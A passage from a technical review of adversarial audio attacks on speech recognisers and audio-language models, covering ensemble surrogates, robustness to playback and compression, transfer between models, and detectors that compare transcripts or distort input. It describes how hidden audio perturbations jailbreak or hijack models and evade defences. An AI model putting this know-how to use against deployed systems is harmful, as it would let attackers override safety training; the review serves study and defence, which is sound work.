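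| 4 | 1 | 100% | – |

Going from one surrogate to two removed nearly all the failures, and going to four cut the perturbation to roughly half the amplitude it had with one. This seems to be strong evidence for ensembles, but the most surprising result may be the 81.25% success rate with a single surrogate. Attacks that try to force a whole sentence usually fail to transfer from one surrogate. When Fang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's older method against the same four online services, it failed on all ten commands every time. Something other than the ensemble must explain most of ZQ-Attack's success.

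The most likely candidate is the starting point. Most attacks start from silence or random noise, but ZQ-Attack starts from a synthetic voice speaking the command, mixed into the song at the lowest volume at which every surrogate transcribes it correctly. The recording therefore contains the command as ordinary speech before any optimisation, and because four different recognisers can transcribe it, others may well do so too. The optimisation then makes the added sound less noticeable while keeping the command recognisable, and one term in its loss keeps the audio close to the sound of the spoken command.

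Several results fit this reading. The attack tended to transfer better to more accurate recognisers. Among the four sizes of Whisper, the smallest needed the loudest perturbation and the largest needed the quietest. Fang and colleagues suggest that better recognisers pick up subtle perturbations because they extract features better. The same pattern would appear if the recognisers were simply detecting a faint voice under the music. Human listeners also sometimes heard it. Over loudspeakers, they identified 3.7% of the commands after two hearings, but with headphones the figure was 22.6%, and in 46% of cases they reported speech in the background.

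Still, most listeners couldn't make out most commands, so the optimised audio is more than a quiet voice. Testing how much the optimisation adds would require comparing the finished audio with the unoptimised voice, mixed into the same song at the same loudness and played to the same targets. Varying the number of surrogates can't answer this question because every run starts from speech.

That comparison is also hard to interpret because adding surrogates changes the attack in three ways. It provides more gradients, and it makes the starting point stricter, since the voice must be loud enough for the least sensitive surrogate. It also makes the final check stricter, since the attack keeps only versions of the audio that every surrogate transcribes as the command. An attacker could apply the starting rule and the final check without combining gradients, so some of the rise from 81.25% to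 100% may come from better screening.

The quieter perturbation doesn't rule this out. The reported loudness for a single command differs between online services, so it must describe the files that worked on each service. An attacker with more working files to choose from can report quieter ones.

The counting rule also raises the success rates in all three rows, because a command counts as a success if at least one of the files made for it works. On the 16 open recognisers, every command succeeded by this rule, but only 65.2% of individual files worked. An attacker who couldn't query the target would face a rate closer to that, which is still high for exact transcripts. Fang and colleagues' surrogate comparison uses only the more generous rule. Two surrogates already reach 98.75% under it, so the comparison can show very little of what four add.

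The targets vary in how independent they are of the surrogates. Ten of the 16 open recognisers are larger versions of the four surrogates. Jasper and QuartzNet are older convolutional recognisers whose training data, like the surrogates', included LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English. The most convincing transfer is to Whisper, which comes from another developer and was not fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and to the online services, most of which don't disclose their design.

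### City noise and two kinds of classifier

Tian, Long and colleagues (2025) show more clearly how the combining rule matters, although their targets don't process speech. In *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain*, they attacked classifiers that sort one-second clips of city noise into ten classes, and counted any misclassification as a success. Some classifiers took the waveform as input and others took a spectrogram.

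The surrogates were two versions of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, one taking spectrograms as input and the other waveforms. Attacks optimised on the spectrogram version alone fooled it 88.6% of the time. When attacks were optimised on an equal average of the two versions' outputs, success on the spectrogram version fell to 73.8%. The waveform version largely determined the joint update.

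Adaptive Inter-domain Ensemble changes the surrogates' weights as the attack proceeds. At each step, it calculates the result of updating the perturbation for each surrogate alone and for both together. If the joint result is much closer to one surrogate's result, the other surrogate gets more weight. With this rule, success on the spectrogram surrogate rose to 89.8%.

That last number doesn't measure transfer, because the attacker had the model's gradients. The paper's averages also include the two surrogates as test models. The table below gives the recalculated gain from adaptive weighting, in percentage points, with surrogates included and for unseen models only. The four base attacks differ in how they smooth the gradient from step to step.

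| Base attack | Spectrogram models, surrogate included | Spectrogram models, unseen only | Waveform models, surrogate included | Waveform models, unseen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 5.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| NI | 7.5 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| VMI | 8.7 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| EMI | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

(For VMI, the paper prints an average of 49.7% for adaptive weighting on spectrogram models, but the individual results average 51.2%. The table uses the individual results.)

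On spectrogram models, about 70% of the gain remains. Average success on the five unseen models rises modestly, from 36.9% to 41.8%. On waveform models, the gain was already small and barely changes. Two of the unseen classifiers had been trained to resist adversarial audio, and no version of the attack fooled either of them more than 8.8% of the time.

The paper also reports results with four surrogates, adding a waveform DenseNet and a spectrogram Transformer to the original two. With equal weights, average success on the six ordinary classifiers unseen in both experiments barely changed, going from 46.3% with two surrogates to 47.0% with four. With adaptive weights, it rose from 49.4% to 52.3%. The largest single gain, 8.4 points, was on the spectrogram DenseNet, whose waveform counterpart was one of the added surrogates.

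Dropping the spectrogram ResNet-18 and keeping the other three surrogates cut adaptive success on its larger relative, the spectrogram ResNet-50, from 69.9% to 39.2%. Including one close relative of the target helped far more than including the extra models.

Dropping it also left one spectrogram surrogate alongside two waveform ones. Adaptive weighting helped most in this unbalanced ensemble, raising average success on the four unseen spectrogram models from 33.9% to 46.2%. The combining rule therefore matters a good deal when one kind of model outnumbers the other, but little when the ensemble is balanced.

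### Targets that contain a surrogate

Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, come closer to speech language models because some of their targets are language models that take audio as input. However, they used sounds such as sirens and barking dogs, and did not test speech systems. Their surrogates were four public versions of CLAP, an audio encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions, and the attack weighted them equally. The table shows how often the attack changed a previously correct answer on two collections of labelled sounds.

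| Target | Relation to the surrogates | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 1 | Contains one of the four, unchanged | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Pengi | Contains a fine-tuned CLAP encoder | 49.8% | 50.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Contains a CLAP encoder trained independently | 18.3% | 19.1% |

The attackers never used Audio Flamingo 1 as a whole, but they did have its exact encoder. An attacker who doesn't know which public encoder a product uses can include all the likely ones in the ensemble. Against this target, the ensemble works because it includes the right encoder, not because it finds a weakness common to all encoders. The effect is much smaller on Audio Flamingo 2, whose encoder is not in the ensemble. Attempts to force a particular wrong label on that model succeeded 3.3% of the time on ESC-50 and 13.1% on UrbanSound8K. UrbanSound8K has only ten labels, so random answers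 would match the chosen one about 10% of the time.

Every attack in the study used all four surrogates, so the results don't show how well attacks optimised on only one would transfer. The choice of surrogates isn't the only limit on transfer, though. With the same four encoders, Torp and colleagues also generated new recordings of the same type of sound, instead of adding a small perturbation to existing ones. This changed 69.2% of Audio Flamingo 2's correct answers on ESC-50. They haven't tested why the new recordings transfer so much better, but one explanation is that the tight limit on a perturbation leaves few solutions that work on several encoders at once.

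### Nothing yet on speech language models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of an ensemble attack on speech language models. Chen and colleagues, whose ten-target table is the fullest account of single-surrogate transfer, suggested ensembles for future work, based on attacks against speaker-recognition systems.

Later work has continued to use one surrogate at a time. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes audio that makes a model give a set reply, such as a claim that it can't hear the recording. The researchers optimised the audio on a local copy of Voxtral-Mini, then sent the files that worked to two commercial models. On the commercial Voxtral-Mini, the files produced the intended misbehaviour 72% of the time on average across six kinds. On Voxtral-Small, which pairs the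 same audio encoder with a different, larger language model, the average was 45%, ranging from 14% for inserting a particular web link to 65% for refusing an ordinary request. The shared encoder evidently accounts for much of the transfer. The researchers still call transfer between models insufficient, especially across model families. The replies they aimed for are also mostly easier to obtain than help with a forbidden request.

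Both studies do use a method similar to the ensemble attack, averaging the loss over several prompts on one model. Chen and colleagues optimised audio to be played after a user's question. Audio optimised on only one question almost never worked after other questions, but audio optimised on five worked at least 73% of the time. In the Voxtral study, audio optimised for one instruction worked on 18–65% of new ones, depending on the misbehaviour, while audio optimised for many instructions stayed above 77%.

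Averaging over examples can therefore make adversarial audio generalise across whatever varies among the examples. There is less reason to expect the same from averaging over models, because a handful of open models isn't a fair sample of closed ones, whereas the five questions came from the same collection as the test questions. The open models may share an encoder that the target doesn't use, and the target may have had much more safety training than any of them.

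Tests on speech recognisers can't show how an ensemble attack would fare against safety training, because recognisers don't refuse requests. A target that is affected by the perturbation but still refuses resembles D, where neither surrogate could be used to find out what the attack required. An ensemble attack might work on speech language models, perhaps quite well on those built from public components, but any figure for how much the ensemble would add is currently a guess.

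### Detecting attacks by comparing transcripts

Defenders can use poor transfer. If adversarial audio fools only one recogniser, a system can run several on the same recording and treat disagreement as a warning. MVP-EARS, a detector from 2019, works this way. An ensemble attack threatens it because the attacker looks for audio that many recognisers mistranscribe in the same way.

Fang and colleagues tested ZQ-Attack against detectors of this kind that used two, three and four recognisers. All ten commands still got through on all four online services. They conclude that the attack resists the detector, and the result does show that agreement between recognisers can't prove a recording is safe.

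The detector may still be useful despite this result, because a command again counted as a success if any one of its files worked. Individual files transferred to open recognisers at an average rate of 65.2%. If the recognisers failed independently, a given file would fool four at once only 18% of the time, and the detector would catch the other 82%. An attacker with 20 files would still have a 98% chance of getting at least one through. Real recognisers don't fail independently, so the true figures will differ, but a detector can catch most files even when every command gets through. The share of files caught matters more to a defender who can block a user after the first few alarms.

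The choice of recognisers matters too, for the same reason as the attacker's choice of surrogates. Three sizes of one recogniser provide little protection, because audio that fools one may well fool them all. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 would make a better pair. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, noise that badly disrupted wav2vec 2.0 barely affected Whisper, so the two transcripts would have differed sharply.

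False alarms limit how strict such a detector can be. The open recognisers in Fang and colleagues' study get between 3% and 12% of words wrong on the harder half of a standard test. A recogniser that gets 5% of words wrong, with independent errors, transcribes a ten-word sentence perfectly only about 60% of the time. A detector that required identical transcripts would therefore flag a lot of ordinary speech, so it has to allow small differences, which gives the attacker some leeway.

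Comparing transcripts suits attacks that change the words. Many spoken jailbreaks leave the words alone, so several recognisers may agree on the transcript and the comparison will miss a successful attack. A text filter can instead check the transcript for harmful content. Chen and colleagues transcribed their undisguised jailbreak audio with Whisper and passed the text to OpenAI's moderation tool, which gave it a harmfulness score above 0.7 out of 1. Disguised versions of the same attack scored close to zero, so this check can also fail, but unlike MVP-EARS it doesn't depend on attacks failing to transfer.

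## Randomising time shift, speed, noise and sampling rate during optimisation

Instead of varying the model, as an ensemble attack does, an attacker can use one model and change the recording slightly at every optimisation step. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed this method for images in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), because a picture that fools a classifier as a file often stops working after someone prints and photographs it. Adversarial audio often stops working too when a loudspeaker plays it into a room or software compresses it before it reaches the model.

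### The expected loss

Let T be a collection of possible changes, each with its own probability, and let t be one change picked at random from it. T might contain every delay between 0 and 100 milliseconds, all equally likely. The attacker minimises the average loss over T:

minimise over δ: E[L(M(t(x + δ)), y)] with t picked from T, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

E is the average, weighted by how likely each change is. An attack without randomisation is the special case in which T contains only "change nothing".

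Nobody can calculate this average exactly when T contains endless combinations of delay and noise, so the attacker estimates it. At each step, the attacker picks m changes, t₁ to t_m, and averages their gradients:

(1/m) × [∇L(M(t₁(x + δ)), y) + … + ∇L(M(t_m(x + δ)), y)].

The next step uses new random changes. Any one estimate may be poor, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

Athalye and colleagues optimised 1,000 images so that a classifier would give them randomly chosen wrong labels, varying the images' rotation, size, position, brightness and noise as they did so. The classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time under new random changes. They also optimised a turtle's surface pattern entirely in simulation and then 3D-printed the turtle. The classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, so the simulation evidently didn't have to match the real world exactly.

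The gradient has to pass back through the model and then through the transformation to reach the audio samples. The attacker picks each random value, such as the length of a delay, and then treats it as fixed, so the randomness doesn't block the gradient. A delay sends each sample's gradient back to the sample's original position. Added noise leaves the gradient unchanged. Resampling and echo turn the samples into weighted sums, and the gradient passes back through the same weights. Compression is harder because formats such as MP3 round numbers. A rounded number usually stays the same when its input changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the attacker has to substitute an approximation.

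### The price of a wider distribution

In a simple example, a recording has two samples, and a model multiplies them by 3 and −1 and adds the results. The attack succeeds when the perturbation's score is at least 0.4. The quietest perturbation that works is (0.1, −0.1), but if a time shift swaps the two samples, its score drops to −0.4 and the attack fails. To succeed in both orders, the attacker needs (0.2, 0.2), which has twice the amplitude, making it 6 decibels louder. If the model's coefficients were 3 and −3, no perturbation could succeed in both orders, because swapping the samples would reverse the sign of the score.

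Athalye and colleagues also observe that a larger distribution of changes generally requires a larger perturbation. If the attacker can't make the perturbation larger, the attack will succeed less often. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) studies this trade-off in adversarial patches for images.

A wide distribution also takes more computing, since every transformation in the average needs its own forward and backward pass through the model. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack that simulates more than 700 rooms and uses all of them at every step, so each step needs over 700 times as many passes as one without randomisation. Most attackers instead sample a few transformations at a time and accept a noisier gradient.

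### What each change does to the audio

At 16,000 samples a second, a **time shift** of 80 samples lasts 5 milliseconds, half the usual step between spectrogram columns. Each 25-millisecond window loses 80 of its 400 samples and gains 80 others, so the values in the columns change. A shift of 160 samples would move the columns along by one place without changing their values, but it can still affect later processing. For example, an encoder that compresses 16 columns into one vector will group them differently.

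Changing the **speed** by resampling alters pitch as well as timing. A 5% speed-up moves a 1,000 Hz component to 1,050 Hz, roughly one band on an 80-band spectrogram. A sound one second into the recording also arrives about 48 milliseconds earlier, a shift of nearly five spectrogram columns. Time-stretching changes the timing but keeps the pitch.

**Noise** masks weak components of the perturbation. If the noise has a tenth of the recording's amplitude and its energy is spread evenly over 80 bands, each band contains noise at about 1.1% of the recording's amplitude. A component at 5% would still stand out in its band, but one at 0.5% would be masked. Since the noise is different at every optimisation step, the attacker can't design the perturbation to cancel it.

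A lower **sampling rate** removes high frequencies. Audio with 8,000 samples a second can't represent anything above 4,000 Hz, and converting it back to 16,000 samples a second doesn't restore the lost frequencies. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) found that about 30% of the energy of their waveform perturbations was above 4,000 Hz. Losing that much could easily ruin an attack, as Chen, Kim and colleagues found when they removed single frequency bands.

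**Frequency masking** prepares a perturbation for that kind of loss. It blanks out random frequency bands in the spectrogram and turns the rest back into a waveform. Developers of speech recognisers introduced it, as SpecAugment, to make training data more varied. In an attack, it penalises any perturbation that works only when all its bands are present.

Simulated **room echo** adds delayed, weaker copies of the sound, like reflections from walls. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later. If it has half the amplitude of the direct sound, it raises the combined amplitude by half at 1,000 Hz, where the two line up, and cuts it by half at 1,050 Hz, where they are half a cycle out of step. Real rooms have many reflections, and the frequencies they strengthen or weaken change when the microphone moves. Qin and colleagues therefore calculated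 echoes for many combinations of room size, reverberation time and microphone position.

None of the attacks below randomly varied speed or sampling rate during optimisation. The evidence on sampling rate comes only from tests on finished audio.

### Playing the audio through a room

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) tried to make DeepSpeech, the recogniser Carlini and Wagner had attacked, transcribe music as a short phrase. They averaged the loss over echoes from 615 recordings of real spaces and added random noise. For each of six pairings of music and phrase, they found audio that worked every time, both through a loudspeaker half a metre away and over the radio.

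The perturbations had to be much louder than in attacks that send a file directly. They were between 13.4 and 0.2 decibels quieter than the music, so their amplitude ranged from about a fifth of the music's to nearly the same. Yakura and Sakuma also chose the successful files by playing 500 intermediate versions ten times each. An attacker who couldn't test files on the target first would probably do worse.

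Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, give the clearest comparison for a speech language model. They optimised short bursts of noise to make Qwen2-Audio output a fixed phrase, such as "Hey Qwen". This is a fixed-phrase test with no spoken request underneath. When they sent the file directly, the attack worked every time without randomisation. They then played the audio through a laptop's speaker, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to the model:

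| Random changes during optimisation | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shift | 0% |
| Time shift and noise | 0% |
| Time shift and frequency masking | 70% |
| Time shift, noise and frequency masking | 100% |

Frequency masking was clearly decisive here, but Sadasivan and colleagues tested it only with the time shift, so it may not be enough by itself. The benefit of noise is much less certain because each percentage comes from ten outputs. If noise had no effect, a gap as large as the one between seven and ten successes would still occur by chance about one time in five.

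The ten outputs also differ only in the random seed used to sample the model's words. They show how reliably the model responds to a recording, but are little evidence of how the attack would work in other rooms or on other phones. The whole comparison used one model, one laptop speaker and one phone. However, the attack still worked every time after the researchers gave the model a new system instruction to ignore background noise.

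The same researchers tested a second attack, meant only to disrupt the transcription of nearby speech, and used random noise at a similar volume as a control. They measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the words it produces and has a minimum of 1. After playback, perplexity averaged 1.0 for clean speech, 3.0 with random noise and 14.1 with adversarial noise. The adversarial noise therefore did much more than mask the speech. But the test had no version without randomised changes, so we can't tell how much they helped.

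### Simulated echo and random delays

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of simulating echo during optimisation, mostly on Qwen-Audio. They played the audio in a furnished room with an air conditioner, a ticking clock, and traffic and conversation outside. On the fixed-phrase test, audio optimised without echo never worked after playback, even with no limit on its loudness. With echo, any-of-ten success was 100% when the user's and attacker's loudspeakers were on opposite sides of the microphone, and 70% when they were on the same side.

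After playback, at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 88% of harmful requests with simulated echo, and for a smaller share without it. If this test used only eight requests, as the transfer tests on Qwen-Audio seem to have done, 88% means seven out of eight.

They also ran the fixed-phrase test on eight models at three distances, with simulated echo every time. The averages below are calculated from each model's results, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

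| Distance to microphone | Per-trial success | Any-of-ten success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 77.8% (66–84) | 99.0% (94–100) |
| 2 metres | 59.8% (40–68) | 80.8% (40–92) |
| 3 metres | 37.0% (22–44) | 59.5% (30–70) |

Per-trial success falls by more than half between one metre and three metres, while any-of-ten success falls more slowly. For BLSP and LLaMA-Omni, the two rates were identical in the transfer tests but differed after playback, probably because each playback reached the microphone slightly differently. At one metre, for example, BLSP has a per-trial rate of 80% and an any-of-ten rate of 100%.

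Chen and colleagues also randomised the gap between the end of the user's question and the start of the attacker's audio, varying it between 0 and 100 milliseconds during optimisation. They then tested gaps across the same range in steps of 10 milliseconds, and the attack on Qwen-Audio worked nearly every time.

It's hard to tell whether the random delays caused this result, because the paper describes no run without them. The test was also easier than it looks, because each tested gap moved the audio by a whole number of columns in the spectrogram used by Qwen-Audio's Whisper-based encoder. The test didn't include a half-column shift, which would have changed the contents of the columns.

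### Processing the finished audio

A perturbation may survive the changes it was optimised for and still fail under others. Sadasivan and colleagues took their strongest "Hey Qwen" audio and changed its sampling rate, which hadn't varied during optimisation. They tested both the original file and the phone's recording of it:

| New sampling rate, relative to the old | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
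|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Phone recording | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The recording failed after every change. Playback seems to have used up whatever tolerance the original file had.

Lost frequencies can explain the failures at lower sampling rates but not those at 1.2 and 1.4 times the original rate, because raising the rate removes no frequencies. The model may have treated the converted audio as if it still had 16,000 samples a second. A clip converted at 1.2 would then have lasted 20% longer, with every pitch lower, and the experiment would partly have tested speed. The paper describes the experiment only as a change of sampling rate, so the cause remains uncertain.

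The phone recording still worked after ordinary noise reduction at every setting except the strongest, which stopped it completely. The most effective processing was EnCodec, a neural codec that compresses audio into a small set of codes and then rebuilds it. No phone recording worked after EnCodec, and the original file worked half the time at the highest quality setting and never at lower ones.

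*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that adversarial images optimised only to withstand random noise also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression better than ordinary adversarial images. The audio results are more mixed. Audio optimised to withstand shifts, noise and masking survived moderate noise reduction, but not neural compression or, after playback, any change of sampling rate.

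Some perturbations survive processing without any preparation. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) introduces WhisperInject, an attack that hides its perturbation in a harmless question about the weather and makes the model give a harmful answer to a different request. The researchers didn't randomise the audio during optimisation. They applied each change only to the finished files, using 23 requests and three models:

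| Change to the finished audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| MP3, 128 kilobits a second | 69.6% | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| MP3, 32 kilobits a second | 43.5% | 21.7% | 30.4% |
| AAC, 128 kilobits a second | 56.5% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| Resampling to 8,000 samples a second | 43.5% | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| Noise at about a tenth of the amplitude | 73.9% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
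| Noise at about a third of the amplitude | 65.2% | 34.8% | 26.1% |

One request accounts for 4.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little. For instance, the apparent benefit of light noise on Phi-4-Multimodal comes from a single request. The larger drops are convincing, especially for resampling on the two Qwen models.

When an attack still succeeds after processing, that is good evidence that part of the perturbation survived, because these recordings contain no harmful spoken request that a lax model could comply with. But survival alone doesn't show that randomisation helped. To show that, researchers need to put audio optimised with and without random changes through the same processing. Sadasivan and colleagues did this for playback, but not for resampling or compression. WhisperInject has not been tested over loudspeakers or on models other than the one it was optimised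 for.

### Is input processing a sufficient defence?

If compression stops nearly all attacks, a company could compress every recording before its model receives it, which takes little compute and no retraining. EnCodec's results against Sadasivan and colleagues' audio and WhisperInject's low success rates after resampling make the idea attractive.

Attacks optimised without accounting for audio processing sometimes still succeed after it. Chen and colleagues applied MP3 compression, AAC compression and added noise to their finished audio. Success on harmful requests fell, most of all with added noise, but any-of-ten success stayed above 20%. Both success rates stayed above 90% on the fixed-phrase test. Some of the recordings in that test worked without any perturbation, and compression is designed to preserve speech, so it can't be expected to remove the spoken instruction they contain.

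A defender can also detect attacks by checking whether the model's output changes suspiciously after a small distortion of the audio. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* tests WaveGuard, a detector of this type designed for speech recognisers, with quantisation, resampling, filtering and a method that rebuilds speech from a simplified model of the voice. Each distortion was scored by its area under the curve, the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless recording. Guessing gives 0.5, and all four distortions scored below 0.6. Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, with scores between 0.71 and 0.85. But at the threshold where the detector missed attacks and flagged harmless recordings at the same rate, that rate was still between 21% and 36%.

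The most serious objection is that an attacker who knows about the processing can add it to T. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) notes that processing can fail against attackers who account for it. Sadasivan and colleagues make the same argument and support it with time shifts, which defeated their attack only when they hadn't used random shifts during optimisation. A time shift is an easy case, since gradients pass through it exactly. Sadasivan and colleagues think attackers could probably adapt to EnCodec as well, but didn't try this themselves.

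Roh and colleagues tested whether their attack on three open speech language models survived ordinary compression. They counted a success when the reply contained an exact phrase, such as a false hiring recommendation. During optimisation, they compressed the audio by random amounts using Opus, a format common in internet calls. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after moderate Opus compression, but each perturbation worked only on the model they had optimised it for.

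Randomisation contributed to this result but wasn't enough by itself. In a test with music, the attack without random compression never worked at the three strongest Opus settings, while the randomised version had a success rate of up to 60%. Yet an ordinary waveform perturbation prepared with the same random compression never exceeded 26% on Qwen2-Audio. The successful attack also constructed its perturbation differently. Both attacks in this comparison altered the audio by about half its original amplitude, so the perturbations were loud.

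These results show that compression is not a sufficient defence, though it can still help. Roh and colleagues hadn't prepared their audio for AAC compression, and when they applied it to spoken banking requests, attack success fell to 2% or less on two of the three models. On the third, Qwen2.5-Omni, success stayed between 54% and 66%.

Whether AAC or MP3 is the safer format depends on how the attacker made the perturbation, which the defender usually won't know. On Qwen2.5-Omni, AAC weakened Roh and colleagues' attack more than MP3 did, but WhisperInject survived AAC much better than it survived MP3.

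## Whether surviving distortion helps an attack reach another model

In research on adversarial audio, "transfer" can mean that the audio still works after a loudspeaker plays it into a room, after someone gives the model new instructions, or on a different model. An attacker who can't see inside the target needs the audio to work on a different model, and the other kinds of transfer may or may not help with that.

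Sadasivan and colleagues use "transfer" in the first two senses. They describe playing their attack aloud as transferring it to the real world. Their test of "transferability" checks whether audio optimised on Qwen2-Audio still works when the same model has a new system instruction to ignore background noise. It largely does, as their noise for disrupting transcription raised perplexity to 12.0 under the new instruction, compared with 14.1 under the old one. That should worry a company that builds a product on an open model and relies on custom instructions for protection. But the test kept the model's weights the same, and Sadasivan and colleagues leave unseen models to future work.

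| | Unchanged audio | Distorted audio |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | Direct attack | Playback robustness |
| **Different model** | Transfer | Attack on an unseen device across a room |

### From robustness to transfer

The case for expecting one property to bring the other has three premises:

1. Perturbations fail to transfer because they exploit fragile details of the surrogate.
2. Random transformations during optimisation remove the fragile details.
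3. What remains is shared by other models.

"Fragile" means different things in the first two premises. In the first, it describes details that don't survive a change of model, and in the second, details that don't survive a change in the audio. The argument works only if these are mostly the same details.

Surviving distortion doesn't necessarily help an attack reach another model. The model from the previous section multiplies a recording's two samples by 3 and −1 and adds the results to get a score. A score of at least 0.4 counts as success, and a time shift swaps the samples. Suppose the attacker uses this model as a surrogate, and there are two possible targets, P and Q.

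| Perturbation | Surrogate (3, −1) | Surrogate after the shift | Target P (2, −2) | Target Q (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The surrogate's coefficients are the sum of P's and Q's, so it responds to both the difference between the samples and their total. A shift reverses the sign of the difference but doesn't change the total. An attacker who optimises with random shifts therefore uses only the total, and the attack works on Q but fails on P. Without random shifts, the attack works on P instead. In this example, robustness to shifts helps an attack transfer only if the target also responds to the feature that shifts leave unchanged.

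*QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a better reason to expect a benefit. It treats a surrogate that receives randomly altered audio as a new surrogate, so randomisation becomes a form of ensemble attack that needs no extra models. This should work well when the alteration roughly imitates the difference between the surrogate and the target. For example, if two recognisers place their spectrogram windows 5 milliseconds apart, a random time shift imitates the difference closely. But no amount of echo or noise imitates the effect of training on different data. The altered surrogates also have the same weights, so they share any quirk that the alterations don't disturb.

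### Robust on one model, fragile on two

A perturbation could survive every room and still depend on one audio encoder. Sadasivan and colleagues' noise for disrupting transcription could easily be an example. They optimised it by pushing the output of Qwen2-Audio's encoder, 750 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, as far as possible from its output for clean speech, without running the language model. At each step they ignored a random half of those numbers so that the attack couldn't concentrate on a few. They also applied random changes to the audio, and the noise survived playback. Nothing in this procedure favours features that other encoders share, so the noise might work on another model that uses the same encoder but do little to models with different encoders.

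An attack can survive distortion without working on another model, at least when the distortion is compression rather than room acoustics. Roh and colleagues' audio usually survived compression but worked only on the surrogate used to make it.

The reverse case is a perturbation that works on two models but fails after a slight shift. This could happen if both models divide the audio at the same moments and the perturbation relies on that exact alignment. Some of the audio in *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) may have had a similar weakness. Yuan and colleagues hid spoken commands in songs by optimising the songs on Kaldi, an open recogniser. They then modified ten of the results with Carlini and Wagner's method until DeepSpeech also transcribed the commands, and Kaldi still recognised them. They didn't test these files over a loudspeaker, because Carlini and Wagner's method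 didn't produce audio that survived playback. The result shows that audio can work on two very different recognisers without any preparation for distortion, though it isn't transfer, because they optimised the files on both models.

### Speech recognisers

*CommanderSong* also provides the earliest evidence for a link between surviving distortion and reaching another model. To make their songs survive playback, Yuan and colleagues added random noise during optimisation. They played the songs in a meeting room through three kinds of loudspeaker, recorded them on a phone 1.5 metres away and gave the recordings to Kaldi, which transcribed between 60% and 96% of the words correctly.

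They then tested playback versions of three commands on products from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-technology company. An online transcription service, which received the files directly, scored 100% on "open the door" and "good night" and 66% on "airplane mode on". A phone app, which received the songs through loudspeakers, scored 100% on the first two and zero on the third. These are impressive results for audio optimised on a single surrogate. However, none of the songs they tried worked on DeepSpeech, including those prepared for playback.

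It's hard to attribute the success on iFLYTEK to the noise training, because Yuan and colleagues didn't test the ordinary versions there. The playback versions also had much louder perturbations. In the two for which the paper reports loudness, the perturbation had about 70% as much energy as the song, compared with 1% to 4% in the ordinary versions. A louder perturbation may well transfer better with or without noise training.

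In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) drew a bolder conclusion from the iFLYTEK result, arguing that the robustness of adversarial features may matter more than how similar the models are. They were responding to the *SoK* survey by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, who had made more than 17,000 adversarial recordings on one version of DeepSpeech and found that they failed on nine others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed the failures to the recordings having overfitted to their surrogate.

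To test this, the reviewers optimised audio on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with Carlini and Wagner's method and added Yakura and Sakuma's technique for surviving playback. They started from two-second clips of songs, tried ten phrases and saved a file every ten steps, which gave 150 files per phrase. Five phrases transferred:

| Phrase | Files that worked on the surrogate | Also on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also on Microsoft's service |
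|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

In total, 325 of the 439 files (74%) worked on Microsoft's service. But the files in each row are snapshots of one perturbation as it developed, so the real sample is ten phrases. Five of these transferred to Microsoft's service, and the other five transferred only in fragments, such as "one one" for "call nine one one". The scoring was also lenient, because a file counted if the phrase appeared anywhere among Microsoft's five most likely transcripts or DeepSpeech's ten, whereas a product would normally act on only the most likely one.

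In the last row, however, audio for "turn off the light" worked almost every time on another company's recogniser and never on the next version of its own surrogate. Similarity between models clearly doesn't fully determine whether an attack transfers.

It is unclear whether robustness explains the difference. The experiment did not include a version without the playback technique, so the only comparison is with another team's recordings, which may have differed in many other ways. Clip length probably had an influence. The reviewers chose two-second clips because these gave better results, and found that the timing of the letters in "weather" was closer to normal speech with clips of one or two seconds than with four. DeepSpeech can accept a "weather" that lasts about 120 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to pronounce. A perturbation that the surrogate processes more like real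 speech might transfer for that reason alone, and an attacker could get one by choosing a different clip.

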